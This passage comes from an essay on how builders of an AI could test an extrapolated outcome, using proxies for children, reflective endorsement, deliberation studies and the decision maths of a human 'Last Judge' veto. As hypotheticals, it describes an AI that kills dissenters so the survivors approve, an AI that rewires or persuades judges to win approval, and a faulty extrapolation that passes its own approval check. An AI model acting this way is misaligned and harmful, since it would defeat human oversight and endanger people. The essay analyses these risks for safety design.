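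Bandman sides with Justice William O. Douglas, who thought the children had a right to be heard because the future at stake was theirs. Bandman asks how many pupils who leave at 14 ever return to the studies that lead to college. He would replace the right to an open future with a right to develop, which includes care and education as well as freedom. That would help a proxy choose between more and less schooling, but it would not help much with uploading, because people disagree about whether an uploaded child would be developing or dead.

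### The circle that Feinberg noticed

According to Jenny Murdoch, Feinberg defines an open future by the right of self-determination and the good of self-fulfilment. Feinberg saw that both ideas are circular. To determine her own life, a woman must already have a self, and she could not have made that self without an earlier one. If fulfilment means satisfying her deepest interests, her parents can make it easy by giving her interests that are easy to satisfy.

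Feinberg's answer is that a child has the beginnings of a self from the start. She is born with a temperament and some talents, and she begins to respond in her own way almost at once. A father who notices that his daughter loves taking machines apart can encourage that, and her enthusiasm then affects what he does next. Her share in her own upbringing grows year by year, so a finished self never has to appear at a single moment. Parents who want to keep her future open should work with her natural tendencies.

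This describes ordinary family life well, and it also answers the problem of Yudkowsky's infant. If the infant's natural tendencies include what her genes prepare her to become, then growing into a human adult is part of her own good even though she has no wish to do it, and the AI would go wrong by extrapolating only her mind.

Inborn tendencies do not settle everything, though. A child could usually grow into many different adults consistent with her tendencies, each of whom might approve of her own upbringing. An AI could also change the tendencies before birth, and the child would then grow up naturally into whatever the AI had designed. And parents sometimes have to decide whether to alter something a child was born with.

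### Cochlear implants for deaf infants

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals and sends them to the auditory nerve. Surgeons place part of it inside the inner ear, and the child wears a processor outside the head. The implant doesn't restore ordinary hearing, but many deaf children who receive one early learn to understand and use speech.

Parents cannot keep every option open by waiting. In 2002, Anu Sharma and colleagues reported that the brain's response to sound usually developed normally in children who received cochlear implants before about age three and a half, and usually did not in those who received them after seven. By the time a girl is old enough to decide for herself, the implant may do much less for her. But the operation can destroy whatever natural hearing she has left, and if her parents and teachers then rely on speech alone, she may grow up without sign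 language or a place among people who use it.

Many Deaf people write the word with a capital letter to mark membership of a community with its own languages and history, and do not think they have lost anything. In 1991, the National Association of the Deaf in the United States condemned the government's approval of cochlear implants for children. In 2000, it took a milder position, describing implants as a tool and not a cure, and recognising parents' right to make an informed choice. In 2007, Alexandra Wheeler and colleagues published interviews with 29 British teenagers who had implants, and found that the teenagers were generally positive about them.

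Both groups know things that a hearing parent does not. The teenagers know what it is like to use an implant, and Deaf adults know how good a life in sign language can be. But each group also judges by values that its upbringing helped form. A girl who grows up with an implant and hearing friends will probably be glad she has the implant. If her parents had refused it and raised her among signers, she might have been equally glad of that, and offended by the suggestion that she needed repair.

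Approval is therefore weak evidence here, but regret can be stronger. Suppose that 95% of recipients would approve if the implant had been the better choice, and 85% would approve even if it had been the worse one. If a parent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the implant was the better choice, one recipient's approval raises that to about 53%, while one recipient's regret lowers it to 25%. Regret is more informative because it occurs despite an upbringing that encouraged approval. Researchers would learn more by finding people who stopped using their implants, and Deaf adults who wish they had been given one, than by counting satisfied people in either group.

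Parents can also reduce the conflict by choosing the implant and teaching the child to sign. At 18 she could take off the processor and live mainly among signers, keep it on, or alternate. She would still be a different person from who she would have been without the operation. But if she disagreed with her parents' choice, she could act on that disagreement, which she could not do if they had given her only one language.

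Uploading differs in that nobody has suggested it works only on small children, so a girl who keeps her body could presumably be uploaded at 20 if she wanted. If uploading her at six months turned out to be a mistake, she might have no body to return to, or she might no longer exist.

### When children can decide for themselves

Children can competently make some medical decisions before they are adults. In 1982, Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell gave imaginary cases of diabetes, epilepsy, depression and bedwetting to 96 healthy people, 24 each aged 9, 14, 18 and 21. The participants chose between treatments, explained their choices and answered questions about what they had heard. In general, the 14-year-olds did about as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds understood less and gave poorer reasons, but tended to make the same sensible choices.

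In 2014, Irma Hein and colleagues studied real decisions by testing 161 patients in the Netherlands, aged 6 to 18, whom doctors had invited to take part in medical research. They used a version of the MacArthur interview designed for consent to research, and compared its results with the opinions of experts who watched recordings. Based on the interview, children younger than 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent, and those older than 11.2 probably were.

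English law sets no fixed age at which patients under 16 can consent to treatment. In the 1980s, Victoria Gillick challenged official guidance that allowed doctors to give contraceptives to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. She lost in the House of Lords in 1985, by three judges to two. Under the resulting *Gillick* rule, a child can consent to a treatment once she has enough understanding and intelligence to fully grasp what the doctor proposes. The rule applies to each decision separately, so the same girl may be competent to consent to a filling but not a heart transplant.

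English courts treat a minor's refusal of treatment differently from her consent. In 1992, the Court of Appeal held that doctors could treat a 16-year-old girl with anorexia against her will. Courts have continued to overrule some refusals by minors who might well have been competent to agree, usually to save their lives. This may be sensible where the treatment is known to work, but in ratification it would be safer to follow a child's refusal than her approval, as it would be with an adult.

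All of these tests measure whether a child can understand and reason about a treatment that adults already understand. Weithorn and Campbell used adults as the standard, and Hein and colleagues used experts. A 14-year-old who passes has shown that she can choose a treatment for epilepsy about as well as an adult. But no adult has shown that they can judge a whole future, so matching adults is little evidence that she can. A child also has less experience of her own values changing. A 12-year-old may understand that an outcome would abolish families but have no idea how she will feel at 35 about having children.

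### What a proxy for a child could defend

A proxy who cannot know what a child will value as an adult can still try to leave her able to disagree. This means protecting her ability to reason, her contact with people who live differently, and her freedom to leave. Millum is right that openness alone does not pick out the options that matter, so the proxy should say which options they are protecting and why these would be good for her.

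The proxy should reject irreversible changes unless waiting would also do permanent damage, as it can with implants. Gerald Dworkin argues that rational people would accept some interference as insurance against making decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. He thinks interference is easiest to justify when it preserves a person's ability to choose later. He would also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere, and require them to use the least restrictive method available. By these rules, a proxy should refuse to have an infant uploaded unless nothing else could save her life.

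Proxies who refused on behalf of all children could have a large effect on a vote. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. If an outcome needed approval from two-thirds of everyone, and every child's vote counted as a no, about 89% of the others would have to approve it. Giving the children's votes to their parents would avoid this, but a mother of four could then cast five votes for her own opinion.

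A proxy should also ask the child. A six-year-old cannot assess compulsory uploading, but she can say that she doesn't want to leave her dog, and her proxy can find out whether she would have to. If she agrees to an outcome, the proxy should be more careful, because she may be repeating her parents' view. Bandman describes Martin, a 14-year-old boy with a cleft palate and a harelip, whose father believed in mental healing and refused to let surgeons operate. Martin agreed with his father. To learn whether this was Martin's own view, somebody would have had to speak to him alone and let him meet people who had had the operation. When a child agrees to an outcome her parents love, her proxy should likewise speak to her alone and let her meet people who have experienced the alternative.

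As she grows, the proxy can hand over the decision in stages, checking what she understands at each stage rather than going by her age. She might first decide matters of daily life, then gain a veto over changes to her own body, and only later help judge an outcome for everyone else. But if an AI is ready to act next year, it will act long before a baby turns 18. Her proxy could at most ask the builders to postpone the irreversible parts for her. In the upload case, that might leave her with a body for years while her parents had none, and somebody would still have to bring her up.

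## Testing an outcome by reflective endorsement

*Reflective endorsement* is the approval that a person gives, or would give, after thinking a matter through under stated conditions. Parents rely on it when they restrict a child and hope that she will later agree, and an AI acting for adults' idealized selves similarly relies on approval that those adults have not yet given. It seems a reasonable test for an outcome too strange to judge at first sight, but someone has to state the conditions, including who does the thinking, when, and with what help. Compulsory uploading could pass under some conditions and fail under others.

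### Frankfurt and Korsgaard

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants it not to move him, while the other is glad to have it. Frankfurt called these desires about desires "second-order" and argued that the unwilling addict acts against his own will when he takes the drug. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should settle what the addict really wants. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) raises a similar doubt using the example of Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, even though the sadistic desire is also hers.

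In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard uses reflection to test whether a desire gives a person a reason to act. The desire passes if the person can step back from it and endorse acting on it in light of what they value about themselves, such as being a good mother or an honest scientist. G. A. Cohen replied with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, and who might reflect sincerely and still endorse a killing. Korsgaard thought he would give up the code if he reflected far enough. If she is right, we learn little from his endorsement until we know how far he has reflected, and anyone who uses endorsement as a test has to decide how much reflection is enough.

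### Five tests

The builders of an AI could turn this idea into at least five different tests of an outcome:

1. The actual self approves the outcome after limited reflection.
2. The idealized self approves the outcome.
3. The people living in the outcome approve of it afterwards.
4. The change happens gradually, and the person at each stage approves the next stage.
5. The actual self approves the extrapolation procedure and accepts whatever it yields.

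### A month to think it over

Suppose the builders give a judge a month with the forecast, tutors who disagree with one another, and friends to argue with. The judge has to understand the forecast, notice what is missing from it, and weigh what they notice. If the judge approves, the builders learn that somebody could explain the outcome to an actual person, and that this person looked for a decisive objection for a month and found none. That is useful evidence about whether anything has gone plainly and disastrously wrong.

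But a month of thought cannot tell a judge something that nobody knows, such as whether uploads are conscious. A judge who already believes they are could reread every argument, grow more confident, and approve an outcome in which everyone has been uploaded, even though everyone in it would be dead if that belief is false.

### Approval by the idealized self

If the idealized self judges the outcome, the actual self no longer has to understand it. Instead, the idealized self must be competent to judge, and the builders must be competent to construct that self. Where both conditions hold, the idealized self's approval is probably the best evidence anyone could get. But the builders can't tell from its approval whether the conditions hold, because a faulty idealized self may approve too.

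In *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI*, Cederborg describes a faulty but highly intelligent extrapolation. The builders want to give Steve's idealized self a veto over the launch of an AI. Their procedure relies on a mistaken assumption about what a human mind is, so it starts from something that resembles Steve in many ways but isn't him. The resulting mind understands what has happened, including that the builders chose the AI's goal because of a misunderstanding, and it dislikes the goal. But it also knows that it does not itself come from a human, and it is so uncomfortable interfering with anything humans have started that it lets the launch go ahead.

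Steve would not have had this scruple. But the actual Steve doesn't see what is wrong with the goal either, so nobody uses the veto. Cederborg adds that the builders could not treat approval of a flawed plan as a warning sign. Any plan that actual people design will involve some misunderstandings, so even a good idealized self would have to approve some flawed plans.

### Approval by the people who live there

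People living in an outcome would have to compare their lives with others they have never lived, so their approval is often weak evidence that the choice was right. The same is true of parents who approve of having had children and people who approve of having grown up with cochlear implants.

Present people's disapproval of an outcome may be much stronger evidence than their approval. Hawkins (2019) argues in *Internalism and Prudential Value* that something can be good in itself for a person at a given time only if she responds to it positively then, or would if she knew about it. She imagines Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, feels drained by it and sees no value in it. It is hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia now.

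Hawkins sets no such condition on goods that a person doesn't yet have. Her example is Martha, an artist who suffers from repeated depressions. A medicine would end them and let her have healthy relationships, but it would change her personality slightly and make her art worse. Even if life with the medicine would be best for her, Martha may feel no desire for it now, because she can't identify with the person she would become.

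If Hawkins is right, a present judge's lack of interest in an outcome does not show that it would be bad for the people in it. But if those people find nothing good in their lives, the outcome is not good for them. Some philosophers would disagree because they think knowledge or achievement can benefit people who don't care about it. Still, the builders have good reason to reject an outcome whose inhabitants find it worthless.

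The inhabitants' love for an outcome is only a weak reason for its builders to accept it. Suppose an AI painlessly kills everyone who would dislike the outcome. The survivors would then all approve, perhaps sincerely. Before relying on the inhabitants' approval, the builders would need to find out how many of the people alive today are among them and what happened to the rest.

### Approval at every step

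When a change happens in stages, the person at each stage only has to judge a small difference. If the person approves at every stage, the builders learn that no single change looked wrong to the person about to go through it.

A person can approve every step of a change that is terrible overall. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi might accept, since he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone. But each pill makes the next one slightly easier to accept, and after enough of them he may be a murderer.

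The risk of losing what matters grows large over many steps, even careful ones. Suppose a person changes in ten steps, and each step has a 95% chance of keeping what matters. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten keep it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty steps, it falls to about 36%. For a 95% chance over ten steps, each step would need a chance of about 99.5%.

If the same AI designs every step, the steps are unlikely to be independent. If a single fault would spoil either all ten or none, the probability that all ten keep what matters is 0.95. At the other extreme, if no two steps ever fail in the same sequence, it is 0.50.

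Approval improves these odds only if people can notice a loss. Suppose the person at each stage approves every step that keeps what matters and refuses half of the steps that don't. If the steps are independent and all ten are approved, the probability that nothing that matters has been lost rises from 0.60 to about 0.77. This estimate may be too high, because someone who has already lost a value can't use it to judge the next step.

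The builders could therefore leave some people unchanged and ask them to compare the final stage with the first. Carlsmith imagines a similar check, in which many copies of him watch over one copy that tries a risky change to its mind. He would trust these copies at first, but less and less as they became more alien to him. The unchanged people would have the same difficulty. They could probably recognise that Gandhi had become a murderer, but they might not be able to tell whether someone with incomprehensible new values had learned something or gone badly wrong.

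### Approval of the procedure

The builders could also ask the judge to approve the extrapolation procedure without seeing a forecast of the outcome. The judge would study the procedure and agree in advance to accept its result, much as two companies agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. This would prevent an AI from winning approval with an attractive forecast. Approval would also be a kind of consent, which may matter to people who object mainly to compulsion.

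Someone judging an extrapolation procedure has to understand what it would do to a mind, including in cases nobody has thought of. Cederborg suspects that no living person understands extrapolation well enough for their acceptance to mean much. Attractive phrases such as "knew more" and "thought faster" fit many procedures that could give opposite results.

It also seems unwise for a judge to promise to accept any result, because the judge then can't use the result as evidence against the method. Carlsmith points out that if you endorse a method of reflection and then learn that it would make you give up something you cherish, you can reasonably count that against the method.

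He also notes that some people might prefer a procedure that fixes certain beliefs early and never reopens them. Suppose a believer approves a procedure that begins by making his faith immune to evidence. If his faith is false, the procedure will produce a very clever version of him who is permanently wrong about it. Even if his approval is sincere, it should not be enough for the outcome to pass the test.

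### Idealizations that disagree

Different procedures could also produce different idealized selves from the same person. Carlsmith argues that people's values are a tangle of intuitions, habits and conflicting desires, and that an idealization has to make them coherent. Facts can settle some of the conflicts. For example, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but he would stop caring about this if he knew the puppy was a simple robot that feels nothing. But no fact determines how much weight to give a general principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. The answer might depend on which books the person read first, or whom they happened to meet.

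To show how far an idealization could go, Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, computing something Carlsmith can't understand. When Carlsmith asks whether this world is conscious, galaxy Joe says that the closest short answer is no, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or has become an alien. A version of Carlsmith that had learned the same facts in a different order might also want something completely different.

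He considers three ways of choosing the right idealization and thinks they all have problems. One is to find a standard that does not depend on the person's own attitudes, such as full information. But this leaves many conflicts unresolved, and any further requirement, such as empathy or a calm mood, already favours some values over others. Another is to use whatever idealization the person now prefers, but people can be undecided or mistaken about that too. The third is to use the idealization that an idealized self would choose, which is circular, like choosing the best voting system by using the best voting system.

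Idealized selves can be useful even when they disagree. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would want to spend their resources eating as many bricks as possible, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. Builders could likewise use many different methods to extrapolate a judge's idealized selves, and reject any outcome that nearly all of them condemn. If only some of them approved of an outcome, whether to accept it would remain an open question.

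Carlsmith thinks the actual person then has to choose which of these selves to listen to, if any. He describes a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self, even if every procedure led to it. This protects people from a monstrous idealization, but it also lets them refuse a wise one, so they still have to be competent to tell the two apart.

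### Rosati's two-tier condition

Connie Rosati, who worried that a fully informed self might not really be the person it advises, tried to give the actual person a say in the idealization. As Hawkins explains, the condition that Rosati proposed in 1996 has two parts. Something is good for a person only if:

1. under ideal conditions for judging, she would want it for her actual self, while imagining that she is about to take that self's place; and
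2. under ordinary conditions, she cares about what she would want under those ideal ones.

The ordinary conditions exclude obvious obstacles to good judgement, such as drunkenness, delusion, intense emotion and clinical depression. Internalism here is the view that a person's good must be connected with something she could care about. Rosati's version is called *two-tier internalism* because the connection depends on both the ideal and the ordinary conditions.

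For ratification, this would mean that an idealized self's approval counts only if the actual self accepts the conditions that produced it. Suppose the builders predict what a judge would want after a century as an upload. While calm and sober, she might say she doesn't care what the upload would want, because she thinks it would be somebody else. Its approval would then fail Rosati's condition. But she might care very much about what she would want after a year of study with teachers from both sides.

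Hawkins doubts that any conditions would make people reliable judges of their own good. Even if such conditions exist, she argues, people disagree about what they are. Her examples include Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil. Maud might trust only what she would want after years of prayer, while someone else might trust what they would want after reading all the medical evidence. Maud may also reject conditions that would make her judgement more reliable and accept ones that confirm her mistakes. Hawkins concludes that no set of conditions is both reliable and acceptable to everyone.

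Sarch (2010) argues in *Internalism about a person's good* that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with two-tier internalism. He also argues that all five of Rosati's arguments for internalism fail.

These are objections to a theory of what is good for people. The builders could use Rosati's condition more modestly, as a rule about what they may say to a judge. Telling Maud that her idealized self agrees with an outcome gives her no reason to accept it if she rejects the idealization. Her disagreement with Martha then becomes a practical problem, because the builders would have to either idealize each of eight billion people in a way that person accepts or impose one method on everyone who objects to it. Rosati's condition would also allow the believer an idealization that makes his faith immune to evidence, because he cares what that version of himself would want.

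### Dave

The builders might require the idealized self, rather than the actual one, to approve the extrapolation procedure that produced it. This seems sensible, because a procedure is probably flawed if it produces someone who knows more and thinks better, and that person rejects it.

Cederborg shows how this requirement could backfire. He imagines Dave, a mind that approves of an extrapolation procedure if and only if the procedure produces Dave. Dave always meets the requirement, however bad the procedure is, while a more thoughtful mind may fail it by finding a fault in the procedure.

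Suppose that extrapolating Steve could produce any of 100 minds with equal probability, and that one of them is Dave. Dave approves of the procedure, but each of the other 99 has a 95% chance of finding a fault in it and rejecting it. On average, about five of those 99 also approve. Requiring approval therefore raises the chance that Dave represents Steve from 1% to about 17%. If the other minds always find a fault, only Dave remains.

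Steve's dislike of minds like Dave could make this worse. Any reasonable extrapolation of Steve might object to a requirement that favours such minds, and would therefore fail it. Steve would then be stuck with Dave as his representative because he dislikes minds like Dave. Nobody would complain. The actual Steve approved the procedure because he didn't understand the problem, Dave is happy with the result, and the AI has no reason to object because the procedure defines its goal.

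The requirement also removes the minds most likely to use a veto well, those that understand a fault shared by the procedure and the AI's goal. Carlsmith makes a related point about self-approval. Someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you see the brainwashing as the moment you discovered the truth.

Cederborg argues that builders should not rely on the requirement or the veto for safety, though he does not argue for abandoning either. He compares the veto to a seatbelt, which is dangerous if the driver thinks it gives complete protection in a crash. If an idealized self rejects its own procedure, the builders should stop and find out why, instead of searching until they find a self that approves. This could reduce the danger from Dave.

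### How the approval came about

The philosopher John Christman holds that whether an attitude is a person's own depends partly on how she acquired it. In a 1991 article, he proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire only if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, free from self-deception, and free from anything that interferes with her ability to reflect. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked instead whether she could reflect on the attitude and its history without feeling alienated from it.

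To apply this condition, the builders could tell people who approve of an outcome how they came to approve of it. Many might be appalled to learn that an AI had altered their brains overnight, and their earlier approval would then no longer count. They might be content, though, to learn that they had changed their minds over decades of argument and experience.

But a thorough manipulator would also make people content with the manipulation. Those people might say, "Yes, it changed my brain, and I'm glad it did." Christman could reply that the AI must have damaged their ability to reflect. But if they reason well about everything else, their contentment may be the only sign of damage, and a person who had benefited from the change would be content too.

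It can also be hard to say which influences interfere with reflection. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without falsehoods or logical errors. Its readers think they have found a more compelling way to live, while altruists who have not read it may regard it as brainwashing. One suggestion is to distrust any method that could persuade people of anything, such as a speaker so skilled that he could have persuaded them of the opposite. But this would also cast doubt on people's attachment to their home town, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. And it may not rule out the novel, which might persuade only because of its content.

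Even so, actual people may be better at judging how a change happened than what it produced. Someone who can't assess the values of an uploaded society could still recognise that an AI had threatened its members, isolated them from their friends or rewired them while they slept. The builders should therefore show the full history of a change to people who have not undergone it. If those people find manipulation, they have good reason to discount the changed people's approval. A history without manipulation proves less, since Cohen's Mafioso could have come to his code by honest reflection.

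### Choice blindness

Most of these tests assume that thinking about a verdict improves it, or at least reveals what a person really believes. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption on ordinary moral opinions.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people walking through a park and had each rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half saw general principles, and the rest saw current issues, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked them to read out and explain three of their answers. The researchers had used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have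 strongly agreed that it should be allowed to.

Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Even when they had chosen 1 or 9, they missed almost a third. Those who said they had strong moral opinions did no better than others, but politically active participants were better at noticing reversals on current issues. Participants who missed a reversal often argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had just stated. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta et al., 2014) notes that other researchers have found this "choice blindness" in many domains. In some experiments, people came to like a rejected option more after researchers had passed it off as their choice.

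This is a problem for a test that relies on a judge's reasons, because people can sincerely defend a verdict they never reached. But the participants were filling in a short survey and had no reason to suspect a trick. A judge who had spent a month on one question would probably notice a reversal. The builders could check by keeping a sealed record of the judge's views and occasionally reading one back to the judge with its meaning reversed. If the judge defended the reversed view, the builders should give little weight to the judge's explanations.

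### The order and wording of cases

Philosophical training doesn't seem to make moral verdicts much more stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral cases affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse.

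In a later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged, in random order, two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to divert the boxcar onto another track, where it would kill one person. The other was to push somebody in front of it or drop somebody there through a trapdoor.

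The participants also chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. In one version, a disease would kill 800 people if nobody acted, and the safe programme would save 200 of them. Some participants read that "200 people would be saved" and others that "600 people would die". People usually prefer the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the risky one when they read about deaths, although the numbers are the same.

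Half of the participants were told to reflect carefully and consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were just as large among philosophers as among other participants, and no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on these problems. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later work has confirmed the findings about philosophers.

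The study shows that builders can't assume a judge is unaffected by order and wording because the judge is an expert or feels certain. It doesn't show that a month of reflection would be useless, since fifteen seconds is very little time. The danger seems greatest when a judge approves an outcome step by step, because somebody has to choose the order of the steps. The builders could show the same material to several judges in different orders and with different wording. If the verdicts changed with the order, they would reflect the presentation more than the outcome.

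### Deliberation in groups

Longer reflection, with information and discussion with other people, can change opinions considerably. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) analysed America in One Room, a 2019 experiment in which 523 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

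Before the weekend, Democrats and Republicans were extremely divided on 26 of the 49 policy proposals they would discuss. Afterwards, they were closer on 22 of the 26, and the change was statistically significant on 19, according to Stanford News (2021). Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, said that participants had begun to see one another as human beings. People's attitudes shifted as they learned how a policy would affect others in the group.

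This supports giving a judge time, information and people to talk to, because a first reaction may change once the judge learns how an outcome would affect somebody else. But the researchers could not show that the new opinions were better, since nobody has a list of correct policies to check them against. Two groups can also come to agree more while both become less accurate.

The participants also seem to have eventually gone back to their old views, according to PolicyEd (2022), an educational website. Even so, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that the participants voted differently from the control group about a year later, a difference they attribute to greater political engagement. If a judge approved an outcome at the end of such a weekend but would have rejected it a year later, the builders would have to decide which verdict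 counts.

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published experiments with the "Habermas Machine", a language model trained to help small groups in Britain find common ground on divisive political questions. Each member wrote an opinion, the model drafted a statement for the whole group, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The model may have found views that people shared, but people can also agree with a statement because it is vague enough for each of them to read their own opinion into it.

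People may also avoid a deliberation that an AI runs. In 2025, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Those who read about AI-run deliberation were less willing to take part than those who read about deliberation run by humans, and they expected it to be worse. If people put off by AI also stayed away from a ratification, the remaining judges might be unusually trusting of AI and therefore too ready to approve what it proposes.

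An AI as persuasive as those that Hackenburg and colleagues tested could sway a whole panel. The judges may not be protected by talking among themselves, since discussion did not make people more accurate in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence if the AI that proposed the outcome also led their discussion. The builders could have a human lead some panels without the AI present. If only the panels with the AI approved the outcome, the builders should suspect that the AI had persuaded those panels.

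## Acting on a yes or a no

Judges and panels reject some good outcomes and approve some bad ones, so the builders have to decide what to do with a verdict. Obeying it can still be the best policy, depending on how often the judge makes each kind of mistake and how much harm each does.

### When an imperfect veto is worth having

Suppose that 20% of the outcomes an extrapolation might produce are bad. The judge rejects 80% of the bad ones but also 40% of the good ones, because many good futures would look strange or horrifying. Out of 100 outcomes, the verdicts would on average divide as follows:

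| | Judge says yes | Judge says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Bad outcomes | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Only 4 of the 52 approved outcomes are bad, so a yes lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 20% to 7.7%. But 32 of the 48 rejected outcomes are good, so a no is mistaken two times in three.

A no that is probably mistaken can still be worth obeying if bad outcomes are bad enough. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1, a bad one −L, and no action 0. Over 100 outcomes, obeying every no gives up 32 in value through the 32 false alarms and avoids a loss of 16L from the 16 bad outcomes that the judge catches. Obeying is therefore better when L is greater than 2, meaning that a bad outcome is more than twice as bad as a good one is good.

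More generally, let p be the share of outcomes that are bad, s the share of bad ones the judge catches, and f the false-alarm rate. Having the veto is better than launching the AI without one when

(1 − p)f < psL

The left side is the average loss from false alarms, and the right side is the average loss avoided by catching bad outcomes. If the builders think only 1% of outcomes are bad, L has to exceed 49.5 for this judge to be worth having, but if they think half are bad, L only has to exceed 0.5. Builders who are overconfident in their own work will therefore undervalue the judge.

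If L is above 12, the builders should not launch even after a yes, because the 48 good outcomes the judge approves add 48 in total and the four bad ones subtract 4L. In this example, the veto is the best policy only when L is between 2 and 12. A more accurate judge would widen that range in both directions. If the judge rejected good and bad outcomes at the same rate, both limits would be 4 and the veto would never help.

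L can easily be this large. If doing nothing would leave humanity a 90% chance of reaching an equally good future later, launching can gain only 10% of that future's value but can lose 90% of it, so L is 9. With a 95% chance, L is 19, and the builders should wait whatever the judge says.

### When doing nothing is costly

These figures are based on the assumption that waiting does no harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The paper considers only people who already exist, nearly all of whom will die within a century if nothing changes. On this view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In a simple example, someone has 40 years left but would live for 1,000 years if the AI worked. Launching it raises their expected lifespan as long as the risk of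 immediate death is below 96%.

If no action is worth −c instead of 0, each false alarm costs 1 + c, and each bad outcome caught saves only L − c. The condition becomes

(1 − p)f(1 + c) < ps(L − c)

For the judge in the example, L must therefore exceed 2 + 3c. If doing nothing loses as much as a good outcome would gain, c is 1 and L must be above 5. The upper limit also rises, from 12 to 25, so builders who think they lose a lot by waiting should be more willing to launch after a yes. The veto never helps if a bad outcome is no worse than doing nothing.

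The veto is more valuable if future generations count, because counting them raises L far more than c. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a delay of a few years would harm them comparatively little. *Full speed ahead* rejects Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position it calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

According to the abstract of Bostrom's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best strategy in many of his models is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The judge could decide whether to ratify the outcome during that pause, but the builders might not be willing to give the judge a month to think.

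### Trying again after a no

Saying no gives up less if the builders can revise the extrapolation and try again. If another attempt is worth 0.5 on average, c is −0.5, and the veto is worthwhile whenever L is above 0.5.

Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, which he calculates would give the programmers 1.6 bits of influence over the future. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among three is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Going through sixteen solutions would give them four bits. Someone who can use an off switch often enough can steer the outcome with it. Yudkowsky forbids this, and calls it gerrymandering to keep looking for a solution that suits the programmers especially well.

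Retries would be fairly safe if each version were good or bad independently of the others. In the example, an approved outcome would then have a 7.7% chance of being bad, whichever attempt produced it, and the chance of at least one approval in three attempts would be 89%. But the same builders would make every version, probably with the same mistaken ideas.

At the other extreme, there is a 20% chance that every version is bad and an 80% chance that every version is good. The judge's mistakes are still independent. If the builders stop at the first yes, the chance that they have approved a bad outcome depends on how many attempts they allow themselves:

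| Attempts allowed | Chance that an approved outcome is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 11.5% |
| 12 | 18.9% |

With twelve attempts, the veto barely changes the chance of a bad outcome, which was 20% without it. A yes that follows two noes leaves a 25% chance, so the builders would have more reason to worry than if they had never asked.

Arbital warns that repeated attempts leave only hidden flaws. If that is right, the share of bad outcomes caught, s, falls with every attempt, and even this table is too optimistic.

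Yudkowsky thinks that a first failure should make the programmers rethink their whole strategy. He suggests very different fallbacks, such as extrapolating an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He would also let the AI itself try other definitions of what humanity "wants", as long as it tries only a few, looks only for one that gives a coherent answer, and settles for one that is good enough. Because the AI would not be searching for a result that somebody likes, the Last Judge who checks the result is less likely to miss its flaws.

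### The temptation to override

People who look at an outcome may also be tempted to replace it with one they prefer. Arbital calls this moral hazard and weighs it against the safety gained by looking. Its example is ancient Greeks deciding whether to look at their future.

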